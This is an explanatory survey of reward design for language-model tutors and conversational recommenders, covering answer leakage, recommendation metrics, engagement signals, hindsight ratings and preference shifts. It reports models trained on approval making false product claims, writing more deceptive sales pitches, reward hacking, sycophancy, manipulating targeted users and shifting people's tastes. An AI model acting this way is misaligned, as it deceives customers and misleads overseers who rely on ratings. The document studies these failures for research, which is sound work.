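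Little of the gain may depend on tutoring. Students of the nearly silent untrained tutor still gained 0.10, compared with 0.13 and 0.14 for students of two older tutors that handed over the solution in most lessons, and 0.21 for students of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts. They use the gain to check that training improved its objective and rely on other benchmarks to rank the tutors.

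The tutor trained without a new problem leaked the answer in 47 per cent of lessons, even with the gates in force. Its student was tested on the original problem, so an answer the student had repeated in its own messages again earned full marks, and the reward conflicted with the gates as in the ETH design. This is the best evidence in the table that the choice of test, as well as the gates, affects how often the tutor gives the answer away.

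The preference model's scores need careful interpretation. *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, points out that the model was trained to favour replies that support the student over replies that give the answer away. A tutor with a gate against telling should therefore score well. But on Eedi, a second collection of dialogues, the tutor without gates was preferred to the human teacher 74 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the tutor trained with the full recipe.

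The ablation also uses only one training run for each row, at one model size. The leak rates of 31 and 61 per cent have 95 per cent confidence intervals of 27 to 35 and 57 to 65, so the choice of test problems is unlikely to explain the difference. Those intervals do not include variation between training runs, which is probably too small to explain a 30-point gap but may explain the smaller differences in the table.

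### The same recipe at other sizes

Training did not reduce leaks in the 27-billion-parameter tutor, which leaked the solution in 9 per cent of lessons both before and after. The student's gain on new problems still rose from 0.22 to 0.29, so the student's results improved without the tutor giving away the solution more often. Training cut leaks from 98 to 32 per cent of lessons for the 14-billion-parameter tutor, which came from an older Qwen generation. The two smallest tutors ended at 31 and 25 per cent, while two of Google's commercial models leaked in 5 and 7 per cent of lessons without this training.

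The largest tutor's results on other measures were mixed. The preference model chose the tutor's messages over the human teacher's 89 per cent of the time on MathDial, up from 82, but on Eedi the figure fell from 84 to 82. Gemini's rating of the mathematical correctness of the tutor's full lessons fell from 4.77 to 4.56 out of 5, despite the correctness gate. A strict pass-or-fail condition in training evidently does not guarantee an improvement in the quality it is meant to protect, at least when the model was already good at it.

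### Why the earlier tutor leaks in 83 per cent of lessons

The released ETH tutor had a leak rate of 83 per cent, far above the 5 to 25 per cent that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reported for tutors trained with a penalty. The two tests compare as follows.

| | Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | Macina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems | 500 from the BigMath collection | 494 from the same collection |
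| Simulated student | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Opening of the lesson | The student's attempted solution, or a message from the tutor | The student's first thoughts or questions |
| Tutor's instructions | Do not reveal the answer | Also do not name the method before an attempt |
| Longest lesson | 16 turns | 22 turns, counting the instructions |
| Judge of leaks | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
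| Leaks by the untrained model | 29% | 93% |
| Leaks by the trained tutor | 5 to 25% with a penalty | 83% |

The row for the untrained model is the most informative, because the model's weights are the same in both columns but its leak rate more than triples. Most of the rise must therefore come from how the lessons were run or how the judge scored them. The problems and the student hardly differ, so they are unlikely causes.

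The most likely explanation is the difference in how a leak is defined. The ETH judge's instructions allowed the tutor to correct mistakes and clarify steps. The newer rules are stricter, and a longer lesson gives the tutor more chances to break them. The new opening may also contribute, because when the student starts with a question and no attempt, a tutor that replies by naming the method has already failed. The ETH tutor was also given instructions that were not used in its training.

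A narrower definition of a leak would give another figure. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026), a program first searches each message for the digits of the final answer, and a language model then decides whether a match is a real leak. Under that rule, a tutor could explain the entire method and still pass if it left out the final answer. The researchers compared the model's judgments of tutor messages with those of two people on 30 examples and found good agreement (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect). This shows only that the model applies the definition as people would, so the definition itself could still be a poor one.

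Scoring one set of transcripts with both judges and both sets of rules would separate these causes. Until then, comparisons within a column are more trustworthy than comparisons across columns.

### Habits the reward never named

EDUARDO's reward doesn't specify any teaching technique, so a change in technique during training shows which techniques helped to raise the reward. To measure such changes, Macina and colleagues used TutorMoments, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built from real mathematics tutoring. Experienced teachers marked points in the transcripts where the tutor had to choose between supporting the student and demanding more. A language model takes over as the tutor at these points and writes three messages, with a simulated student replying in between. A classifier then sorts the model's moves into 13 kinds.

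The 27-billion-parameter tutor's requests for an explanation or justification rose from 9.0 to 21.8 per cent of moves. In one replay, the student had to say which of two sequences was arithmetic. The untrained model explained that one sequence adds 2 each time and the other multiplies by 2, then told the student which option to check. The trained tutor asked for the key difference, and the student explained it. This change makes sense under a masked test, where an explanation helps only if it appears in the student's messages.

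The reward is only one possible cause. The gates penalise telling, and the tutor's explanations fell from 18.5 to 3.9 per cent of moves and supplied answers from 15.5 to 2.2, so other moves had to make up a larger share. During training, the tutor was also told that students remember best what they work out and "put into their own words", which nearly names the technique. Macina and colleagues compare the untrained model with the full recipe, so their figures do not separate the effect of the masked test from that of the gates or the instructions.

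The largest increase was in guiding questions, from 23.2 to 41.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues class these as support because they lead the student towards a particular answer without asking for reasons. The trained tutor therefore steers students more, as well as demanding more reasoning from them. When Macina and colleagues gave the tutors a prompt describing the benchmark's criteria, Claude Opus 4.8's score for demanding more at the right moments rose from 0.48 to 0.92, while the trained tutor's rose from 0.44 to 0.67. They interpret the trained tutor's smaller gain as a sign that training had already built in the behaviour, but it could equally mean that the tutor had become less responsive to prompts.

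The share of tutor moves that set the student independent work fell to 0.0 per cent. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help so that the student learns to manage without it, and the benefit appears over later problems. An EDUARDO episode contains one problem and ends with a test. Working alone may produce fewer usable notes than answering guiding questions, and any independence it builds comes too late to affect the reward. The measurement somewhat exaggerates the drop, because a replay with three tutor messages gives the tutor little room to step back. Encouragement, which is not part of the reward, stayed rare at about 2 per cent of moves.

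### Paying for benefits that come later

A designer who wants to restore such habits could make the episode longer, so that it covers several problems and the student solves the last ones without help. The reward would then come later and be noisier, and it would be harder to tell which message led to it. The designer could instead predict the later benefit and reward it immediately. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) does this for a program that chooses what a learner should study or review. Its method estimates each item's half-life, a measure of how quickly the learner's chance of recalling it decays. A review that lengthens the half-life is rewarded immediately, in addition to the reward for learning new material. The learner doesn't have to return for a test weeks later, but the accuracy of the reward depends on the model of forgetting.

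Trials in schools can directly measure learning over a longer period. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* describes a five-month trial in high schools in which reinforcement learning chose the difficulty of the next practice problem for students with a language-model tutor. These students did better on a final exam, taken without help, than students who followed a fixed sequence. The policy chose only the problems, not the tutor's messages, so it had far fewer options to learn about from scarce data.

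Real pupils can also take a transfer test. In a British trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors supervised messages drafted by Google's LearnLM. After this help, pupils answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent after help from a human tutor alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the advantage is tentative. In the ETH comparison, where the test repeated the original problem, a LearnLM model had raised the solve rate by only 4.3 points. A tutor that looks weak on that kind of test may still do well on transfer, which matters more. Few studies can check this. Of the 88 that *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* examined, ten measured learning in people, and only one of those tested transfer or delayed retention.

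## Turning satisfaction with a recommendation into a reward

There is no equivalent of a test after a lesson for whether a chatbot has suggested a good film or television. That depends on what the person wanted and how the film or television turned out, and the conversation usually ends before anyone knows. Designers of *conversational recommenders*, programs that talk with people about what they want and then suggest something, therefore have to rely on partial measures. They can check a suggestion against a record of what the person liked, ask a simulated user, measure how much the program learned about the person, track attention and mood, or count purchases.

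### A match with something the user liked

The simplest measure checks recommendations against a record of what people liked. *Rank-GRPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2025) uses about 383,000 Reddit conversations in which people mentioned or asked for films, together with the films each person responded to favourably. The model takes a conversation and writes a ranked list of titles. A title counts as relevant if it is one of the films that person liked.

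Two standard measures score such a list. Suppose the person liked two films and the model puts them in second and fifth place. *Recall* at 5 is the share of the liked films that appear in the first five places, here 2/2 = 1. Recall at 3 is 1/2. Recall ignores the order within the cut-off, so a second measure, *discounted cumulative gain*, gives more credit for higher places:

DCG@N = Σ rel_k / log₂(k + 1), summed over the places k = 1 to N.

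Here rel_k is 1 if the film in place k is relevant and 0 otherwise. The film in second place adds 1/log₂3 = 0.63 and the film in fifth place adds 1/log₂6 = 0.39, for a total of 1.02. The best possible order, with the liked films in first and second place, would total 1.63. Dividing 1.02 by 1.63 gives a normalised score (NDCG) of 0.62.

DCG can serve directly as a reward. Zhu and colleagues set rel_k to 0 for a film that has already appeared, since otherwise a model with high confidence in one title could fill the list with it. Ordinary GRPO would give a bad fifth suggestion credit for a good second one, even though the second was written first. Rank-GRPO instead compares the fifth title with the fifth titles of the other lists in the group, and in its most successful version each title's reward is only its own rel_k. With Rank-GRPO, a three-billion-parameter Llama model reached a recall of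 0.237 in its first twenty titles, compared with 0.219 with ordinary GRPO and 0.154 before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, without special training, reached 0.215.

This reward depends only on the titles, so overpraising a film doesn't raise it. But the record covers only films that came up, so a film that the person would have loved but had never heard of counts as a miss. The low recall therefore partly reflects gaps in the record. The model also doesn't learn which questions to ask, because it writes one list after a conversation between other people.

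*Mitigating Reward Hacking in LLM-based Recommendation* reports that even language-model recommenders trained on real preferences sometimes kept improving on their training objective while their recommendations stopped getting better or got worse. It attributes this to training that focuses too much on a small set of comparisons between items. Its remedy, SIRIUS, adds signals to help the model tell relevant items from irrelevant ones.

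### A simulated user's response

Training a conversational recommender requires a user for it to converse with. Xiang, Pan and Wei (2026), in *User Simulator-Guided Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Reasoning LLM-based Conversational Recommendation*, trained a language model to play this user. The simulated user comments on each list of ten films without knowing which film is the target, and the recommender revises its list after each comment, for up to five turns.

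The simulated user's opinion does not enter the reward of this system, called SMTPO. The recommender earns 1 if the target is on the list. If the target is in place p of ten, it earns a further

r_rank = 1 − (p − 1)/10,

so third place is worth 0.8. Smaller considerations are the format of the answer and how closely the recommender's written summary of the user's tastes resembles a reference description. On INSPIRED, a collection of film conversations between paid volunteers, the target was on the final list 27.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.3 per cent without reinforcement learning. The comments mattered. The figure rose from 16.1 per cent in the first turn to 27.3 in the fifth, but only to 18.1 when Xiang and colleagues replaced the comments with irrelevant chat.

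An example conversation in the paper shows what such a reward can fail to measure. A user asks for a superhero film like *Guardians of the Galaxy*, and the target is *Joker*. The simulated user twice says that it enjoys team-up films with heroes such as Iron Man. The recommender concludes that the user wants crime dramas with a dark atmosphere and puts *Joker* first. The user never mentioned crime, but *Joker* is a crime film, so the guess earns the full reward. The recommender may have based the guess on patterns in the training data. A real person who had asked twice for Marvel team-ups might well feel ignored.

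In Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), *USB-Rec*, the simulated user does give the score. It knows the target and compares the recommendation with it:

s = 2 if the recommendation matches the target or seems better, 1 if it seems comparable, 0 if it seems worse.

This can credit a good alternative that exact matching would count as a miss. But the score now depends on an opinion, which the recommender's sales talk may influence. Wen and colleagues ran two simulated conversations for each training example. If either scored 2, they trained the model to prefer its own reply to the one in the recorded dialogue. Otherwise, they trained it to prefer the recorded reply.

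The gains were small. On ReDial, another collection of film conversations, the average score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 1.18 to 1.23, and 0.04 of that gain came from first imitating recorded dialogues. The same model without this training scored higher, at 1.25, when it tried out several replies on an internal simulated user before answering. Wen and colleagues used the same kind of simulated user for training and for the final test, so a model that had learned the simulated user's preferences would score well on both.

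### Less uncertainty about what the user wants

Both systems need a known target, which a shop rarely has. Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Be Sure*, a paper from Amazon, instead reward a message for making the recommender less uncertain. After each reply from the user, the program asks the model several times for its top films and counts how often each film r appears. If p(r) is a film's share of all the suggestions, the uncertainty is the entropy

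H = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r),

and a message earns the entropy before it minus the entropy after the user has answered it.

Suppose the model writes five lists of five films. If all 25 suggestions differ, the entropy is log₂25 = 4.64 bits. If all five lists contain the same five films, it is log₂5 = 2.32 bits. A question whose answer moves the model from the first case to the second earns the difference, 2.32 bits. The full method also gives more weight to films ranked higher in a list.

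SpeakRL uses a judge to score questions, but here a question is rewarded only if the answer narrows the recommendations. In one example, a language-model judge gave two replies to a request for a comedy similar marks for interactivity, 0.9 and 0.8, but the first reduced entropy by 1.73 bits and the second by 0.73. Bai and colleagues point out that suggesting a few films and asking for a reaction can be as informative as asking which kind of comedy the user likes.

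The entropy reward was used to choose between pairs of replies, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on the choices. On ReDial, the trained model recommended the target film to simulated users in 31.6 per cent of conversations, up from 25.4 per cent before training. A version that measured the fall in entropy over the whole conversation reached 32.8 per cent. A reward modelled on CollabLLM, which used the target film and a judge of interactivity, reached 30.0 per cent. On INSPIRED the entropy reward also did better, by 27.9 to 26.6 per cent, but that difference is close to the variation between runs. Matching the CollabLLM-style reward is a good result, because the entropy reward doesn't use the target film.

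A recommender can be certain and still be wrong. It could become more certain by steering everyone towards the same famous films, or by asking leading questions that people tend to agree with. Bai and colleagues did not test for this, and their method gave the model little opportunity to learn such strategies because they only relabelled existing replies. A model that earned the entropy reward in live conversations would have much more room to experiment.

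### Attention, mood and purchases

Signals such as attention need no target either, and services can collect them without asking users. In *RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a reward that combined engagement, the change in the user's mood after a recommendation, and the similarity between the request and the film. On ReDial, the share of cases with a correct film in the top five rose from 42.3 to 56.0 per cent. They also report a 17.1 per cent gain in satisfaction, but they calculated satisfaction from mood and simulated engagement, both of which the model had been trained to raise.

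The trained model also used more positive language. That could be a sign of better service, but a reward for improved mood reinforces cheerfulness whether or not the film is good. Long engagement is just as ambiguous, since people may keep talking because they enjoy the conversation or because they haven't yet got what they came for.

Although a purchase costs the buyer money, it shows only that the buyer expected to like the product, and the seller may have created that expectation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated buyers. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, with instructions to stay truthful. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated buyers with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the winning pitch. In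 a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the buyers' comments.

The paper's summary gives a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from contests in which the trained Llama beat the untrained model 56.3 per cent of the time, 6.3 points above an even split. The deception figure is a relative increase from a low starting point, and it comes from the other version of the training.

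| Model and training | Wins above 50% (points) | Deceptive pitches before | Deceptive pitches after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | +6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | +5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | +0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |

The 14 per cent rise amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in a thousand. El and Zou had GPT-4o check all the pitches three times, and two of the checks found the same rate, 2.54 per cent, before and after this training. Qwen became more deceptive in relative terms but hardly sold any better, which weakens the idea that models have to deceive more to sell more.

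A second set of simulated buyers, described by age, income and similar facts, gives clearer evidence. With text feedback, the share of Llama's pitches that were deceptive rose from 2.44 to 3.58 per cent, and was higher in every check after training than in any check before it. In one pitch from the main experiment, a watch case was described as "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description did not mention silicone.

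Some of the added appeal carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). But they only said which product they would be more likely to buy and never found out whether the description was accurate. Each model in *Moloch's Bargain* also wrote a single pitch rather than holding a long dialogue, so buyers could not ask questions, such as whether the case was really silicone.

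### Rating the advice before or after its consequences

Purchases and end-of-chat ratings share a weakness, which is that both come before the buyer has used the product. Suppose an assistant can answer a question about a television honestly or overclaim, and customers rate the honest reply 3 out of 5 at the end of the chat and 4 after using the television. They rate the overclaiming reply 5 at the end of the chat and 1 after use.

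| Reply | Rating now | Advantage now | Rating after use | Advantage after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 | −1 | 4 | +1.5 |
| Overclaiming | 5 | +1 | 1 | −1.5 |

The ratings average 4 before use and 2.5 after. Training on the ratings given before use makes overclaiming more likely, while training on those given after use makes it less likely. Training on thumbs-up clicks in a chat window also makes overclaiming more likely if people click before they have acted on the advice.

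A designer might take a weighted average of the two ratings, with weight w on the later one. The honest reply then earns 3 + w and the overclaiming reply 5 − 4w, so the honest reply earns more only if w is above 0.4. If a service instead uses the first rating whenever a customer doesn't return to give a second one, the same threshold applies to the share of customers who return. If 30 per cent return, the honest reply earns 3.3 on average and the overclaiming one 3.8.

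Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call the later judgment *hindsight* and simulate it, so training doesn't have to wait for customers to use what they bought. They explain that a customer's rating at the end of a chat depends on a forecast of how the product will turn out, and the assistant's claims shape that forecast. In their method, a separate *world model* supplies the outcome without seeing the chat. It can be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant can't improve the outcome by exaggerating.

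The simulation has to run long enough to include the consequences. Liang and colleagues prove that, when comparing two policies, stopping after N steps changes the difference in their value by at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the factor by which each further step counts for less, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in a step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. A television's resolution is clear as soon as someone switches it on, but a course that promises a better job may need a much longer simulation.

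### The shopping assistant

Liang and colleagues' main experiment simulates a shop with three products in each category. A customer wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution, and in some cases also prefers the cheapest suitable one. The assistant sees a table listing each product's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask. Llama-3.1-70B plays the customer and simulates the outcome, and the assistants are the much smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

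The researchers know what each customer needs, so they can calculate a *true utility* that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion:

- U = 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- U = −1 if the product lacks the required feature;
- otherwise, U = the lowest price of a suitable product / the price paid.

In one example, two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438. A third costs $1,010, and its resolution is unspecified. Buying the $1,438 set has a utility of 1, and buying the $1,860 set has a utility of 1,438/1,860 = 0.77. An assistant trained on early ratings said that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. If that set turns out not to have 8K resolution, the utility is −1. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

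For the training data, the simulated customer talked to the assistants of two shops and chose the one with the better service. It chose either at the end of the chats or, in the condition called *partial hindsight*, after learning whether the product it had bought had the required feature. Liang and colleagues trained models on each set of about 10,000 choices, separately with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the predecessor of GRPO. The results for Llama-2-7B follow, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

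| Method | Choices made | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | At the end of the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | With partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | At the end of the chat | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | With partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The assistant with almost perfect ratings harmed its customers the most. No purchase scores below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of its customers bought something unsuitable. PPO did more harm than DPO, perhaps because it keeps generating new replies, which gives it more chances to find claims that please customers. Hindsight made the average utility positive but not high, compared with 0 for an assistant that persuaded everyone to buy nothing.

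When the assistant's own small model simulated the outcomes in place of Llama-3.1-70B, PPO with hindsight still reached a utility of 0.12, which supports the claim that the world model doesn't have to be very accurate. Liang and colleagues also found that training on early ratings raised satisfaction and lowered utility when the assistants recommended restaurants and courses. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented statements, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering fell from 0.57 to 0.50 after training on early ratings in the shop, but was 0.58 after training with hindsight.

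### The same assistants with human customers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Half talked to a version of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on early ratings, and half talked to a version trained with hindsight. They could ask about the feature or the price, and they received replies the model had written in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose to keep or return the product.

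| | Trained on early ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two assistants apart at the end of the chat, and saw the difference only once they knew what they had bought. Their first ratings of the assistant trained on early ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility, so an operator who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either version.

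The experiment was artificial. It used ten shopping tasks and took about five minutes, buyers spent none of their own money, and the researchers set the requirement. Buyers gave the second rating immediately after learning whether the product met that requirement, so it was bound to track true utility closely. Someone who had lived with a television for a month might care more about the sound or the remote control. The study is good evidence that early ratings can fail to reveal false claims, but much weaker evidence of how people judge advice over time.

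Partial hindsight covers only the product the customer bought, so an assistant can also earn a good rating without serving the customer well. In another example, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines have them, at $950 and $770, and a third costs $584 but its racks are unspecified. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 machine met the requirement. The customer bought it, and hindsight would confirm that the racks were adjustable. The utility was 770/950 = 0.81, and the customer never learned about the $770 one. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight. They also tested *oracle* hindsight, where the customer learns about all the products before judging, but a real buyer rarely has that information.

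### Changing what the user wants

Hindsight helps when an assistant gives people false beliefs about a product, but it helps less when the assistant changes what they want. Suppose an assistant persuades a customer that 8K resolution isn't worth the money, and the customer happily buys a 4K television. The customer's ratings will be high both right after the conversation and in hindsight, whether the advice was excellent or the shop just wanted to clear excess stock. The theory behind RLHS does not cover this case, since it treats the customer's preferences as fixed.

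Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, explain why training a recommender for long-term engagement gives it an incentive to change people's tastes. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more material for them or because strong tastes lead to more engagement than mild ones. Suppose that a viewer values documentaries at 0.8 and thrillers at 0.4, and that each session's engagement equals the value of what the recommender shows. Ten documentaries produce a total engagement of 8. If three thrillers are enough to raise the viewer's taste for thrillers to 1, ten thrillers produce 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 1 = 8.2. Over five sessions, documentaries would produce more engagement than thrillers (4 versus 3.2), so the incentive appears only when the recommender is trained to maximize engagement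 over enough sessions.

The reward doesn't measure whether the viewer changed along the way, so this can happen even if the program never represents persuasion as a goal.

Carroll and colleagues propose comparing the viewer's tastes with those the viewer would have had without the recommender. They estimate the latter roughly, using a program that recommends at random. They then value the same items under both sets of tastes and subtract the difference from the reward. If the viewer's taste for thrillers would have stayed at 0.4, the ten thrillers are worth 4 under that taste instead of 8.2. Subtracting the difference of 4.2 leaves a reward of 4, which is less than the 8 for documentaries.

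They tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes changed according to a model from earlier research. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning pushed users' tastes towards a single point. One that looked only at the next choice did the same, but less strongly. By the researchers' measure, the reinforcement-learning recommender was 35 per cent worse than the one that looked only at the next choice, which was 40 per cent worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The penalty is deliberately cautious and also discourages changes that people would welcome, such as a change in taste for someone who asks for an introduction to jazz.

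The difficulty is deciding whether the person's judgment before or after the change should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which Carroll co-wrote, extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover preferences that change. It replaces the single reward function with a family R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences and the program's actions can change θ. The same event can then be good under one θ and bad under another. Ten documentaries beat ten thrillers by 8 to 4 under the viewer's original tastes, but lose by 10 to 8 under the tastes that the thrillers created. The paper compares eight definitions of what an aligned program should do and finds that each either fails to rule out undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

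### Which effects have appeared in conversation

The evidence for these problems comes from quite different systems, and only some of them held conversations.

| Effect | Where researchers observed it |
|---|---|
| Higher ratings and worse purchases after training on early ratings | Trained shopping assistants, with simulated and human customers |
| A cheaper suitable product left out | One example from a trained shopping assistant |
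| More deceptive claims after training on simulated buyers' choices | Models that wrote single sales pitches |
| A better training objective without better recommendations | Language-model recommenders trained on preference data |
| Changed tastes after training for long-term engagement | A recommender that chose lists of items for simulated users |

The first effect is the best established for conversational recommenders, though the chats were short and the products were invented. The claim that an agent selling over many turns would become more deceptive is inferred from the single pitches, and the shopping assistants make it more plausible. In a longer conversation, the agent has more chances to mislead, but the buyer can also ask more awkward questions.

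None of these experiments showed a trained conversational recommender changing what people want. It should have the same incentive to do so as a program that chooses lists of items, and it has more ways to do it because it can also argue for a particular taste. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to record people's preferences before they used the recommender and again weeks later, then compare the changes with those in people who used a different recommender or none.

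## Using ratings and continued use by real people

The shoppers in the RLHS experiment learned whether their television met the requirement because the researchers invented both the shop and the requirement. A company with millions of real users seldom finds out what they wanted or what happened after they closed the chat. It can see, though, who pressed a thumbs-up button, how long each conversation lasted and who came back.

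Developers have good reasons to train on these signals. Users supply them for free, and a large service collects many of them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, that paid annotators, who follow written guidelines, may not share the priorities of everyday users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn from such feedback to suit its replies to each person, but their experiments show that it can also learn which users to manipulate.

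### What a click or a return visit records

A thumbs-up or a heart records how someone felt about a message when they clicked. Few people click. Users of Meta's AI assistant, for example, give a heart to about one message in a thousand. These hearts are concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use one to end a chat warmly, so hearts are a better measure of whether a conversation ended on friendly terms than of whether an answer was correct.

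Session length can be measured for every conversation because users don't have to click a rating. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes its use at Chai Research, which runs a platform for casual conversation with chatbots. The company trained a reward model on labels taken automatically from users' behaviour, and the system rejected candidate replies that scored low. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70 per cent longer, and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30 per cent. People use such a platform for the conversation itself, so its length is closer to the goal than it would be in a shop or a classroom.

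Long conversations and frequent visits don't always go together. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examines the use of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. The 10% of users with the most sessions had shorter sessions than average, and the 10% with the longest sessions came back less often. These are only correlations, but they suggest that rewarding long sessions could favour different chatbots than rewarding return visits.

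Return visits take days to observe and depend on much besides any single reply, so Han and colleagues looked for an early signal that predicts them. Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the heart ratio on the first day went with 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week, which is about the difference between a 50 and a 52 per cent chance. The same rise in thumbs-up went with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds. People who already like a product may both click more and return more, so the figures don't show that training a model to get more hearts would bring users back.

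### A tutor rewarded for engagement

A student can be fully engaged and learn nothing. Olukola and Rahimi (2026) built a simulation around this possibility in *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the tutor, which is not a language model, chooses one of eight actions, such as giving a hint, setting an exercise or encouraging the student. Formulas then update the simulated student's engagement and their mastery of 27 programming concepts. Encouragement raises engagement more than any other action and, by design, teaches nothing. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that this is a worst case, since real encouragement can keep a struggling student going.

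They compared four tutors over 18,000 interactions.

| Reward | Encouragement, share of actions | Periods with too little demand on the student | Hacking index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 25.8% | 70.8% | 0.645 |
| Mixture of engagement, mastery and suitability | 32.6% | 58.0% | 0.317 |
| The same mixture, with constraints | 12.2% | 5.8% | 0.102 |
| Mastery only | 1.9% | 39.1% | 0.105 |

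The index multiplies two numbers. One is the tutor's total reward as a share of the highest total among the four. The other combines how often the tutor let mastery stall (a), demanded too little effort (b) or let engagement run ahead of mastery (c):

index = (V / V_max) × √((a² + b² + c²)/3).

The unconstrained mixture scores 0.524 × 0.606 = 0.317. A tutor scores high only if it both earns a lot of reward and often breaks the rules.

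The program multiplied changes in mastery by 100 and changes in engagement by 3, then gave them weights of 0.5 and 0.3 in the mixture. One encouragement that raised engagement by 0.8 could therefore earn 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72, while a typical gain in mastery of 0.01 earned 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. A signal's influence depends on its scale as much as its weight.

The constraints barred the tutor from teaching a concept before its prerequisites and set a minimum for the average demand on the student over ten actions. That minimum is also one of the three rules in the index, so part of the fall from 0.317 to 0.102 is automatic. Fewer violations of that rule alone would have lowered the index only to about 0.26. The constrained tutor also let mastery stall less often and kept engagement closer to learning. Its students learned slightly more than the unconstrained tutor's, but the difference was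 not statistically significant.

Olukola and Rahimi conclude that reward design alone may be insufficient. Their mastery-only tutor weakens that conclusion, because it had no constraints but scored almost the same as the constrained tutor, and its students learned about as much. However, two thirds of its actions were explanations, which left the student with little to do. The simpler lesson is to leave engagement out of a tutor's reward when a good measure of learning exists. In the simulation, mastery was a known number, which it never is in a real classroom. *MC-CPO* (2026), a follow-up, moves such constraints into the training algorithm.

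### Why people reward the wrong reply

People tend to like replies that agree with them, so a model rewarded for approval can learn *sycophancy*, flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy, even if agreement is not an explicit part of the reward. Rewards for a pleasant tone carry a similar risk. When He and colleagues emphasised friendliness in the reward for their ward-round tutor, the tutor became overly agreeable, so they added a large penalty for failing to correct unsafe clinical reasoning, whatever the tone of the reply.

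Users also give most ratings before they can see a reply's consequences, a problem that hindsight ratings address. Some users may reward harmful replies on purpose, to steer the model towards producing more of them.

An agent that acts on a user's behalf creates a further problem, because the user may see only part of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), by Lang and colleagues, analyses the consequences mathematically. Write J for the average real value of a policy's work, and J_obs for the average value that people assign after seeing only part of it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which they overestimate the work and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

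J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Training on people's ratings raises J_obs, a policy's performance as people judge it, which can differ from its true performance, J. Suppose the trained policy has a higher J_obs than the policy with the highest J, but a lower J. Then E⁺ − E⁻, how much people overestimate a policy's work minus how much they underestimate it, must be larger for the trained policy. People must overestimate its work more than the best policy's, which the paper calls *deceptive inflation*, or underestimate it less, which it calls *overjustification*.

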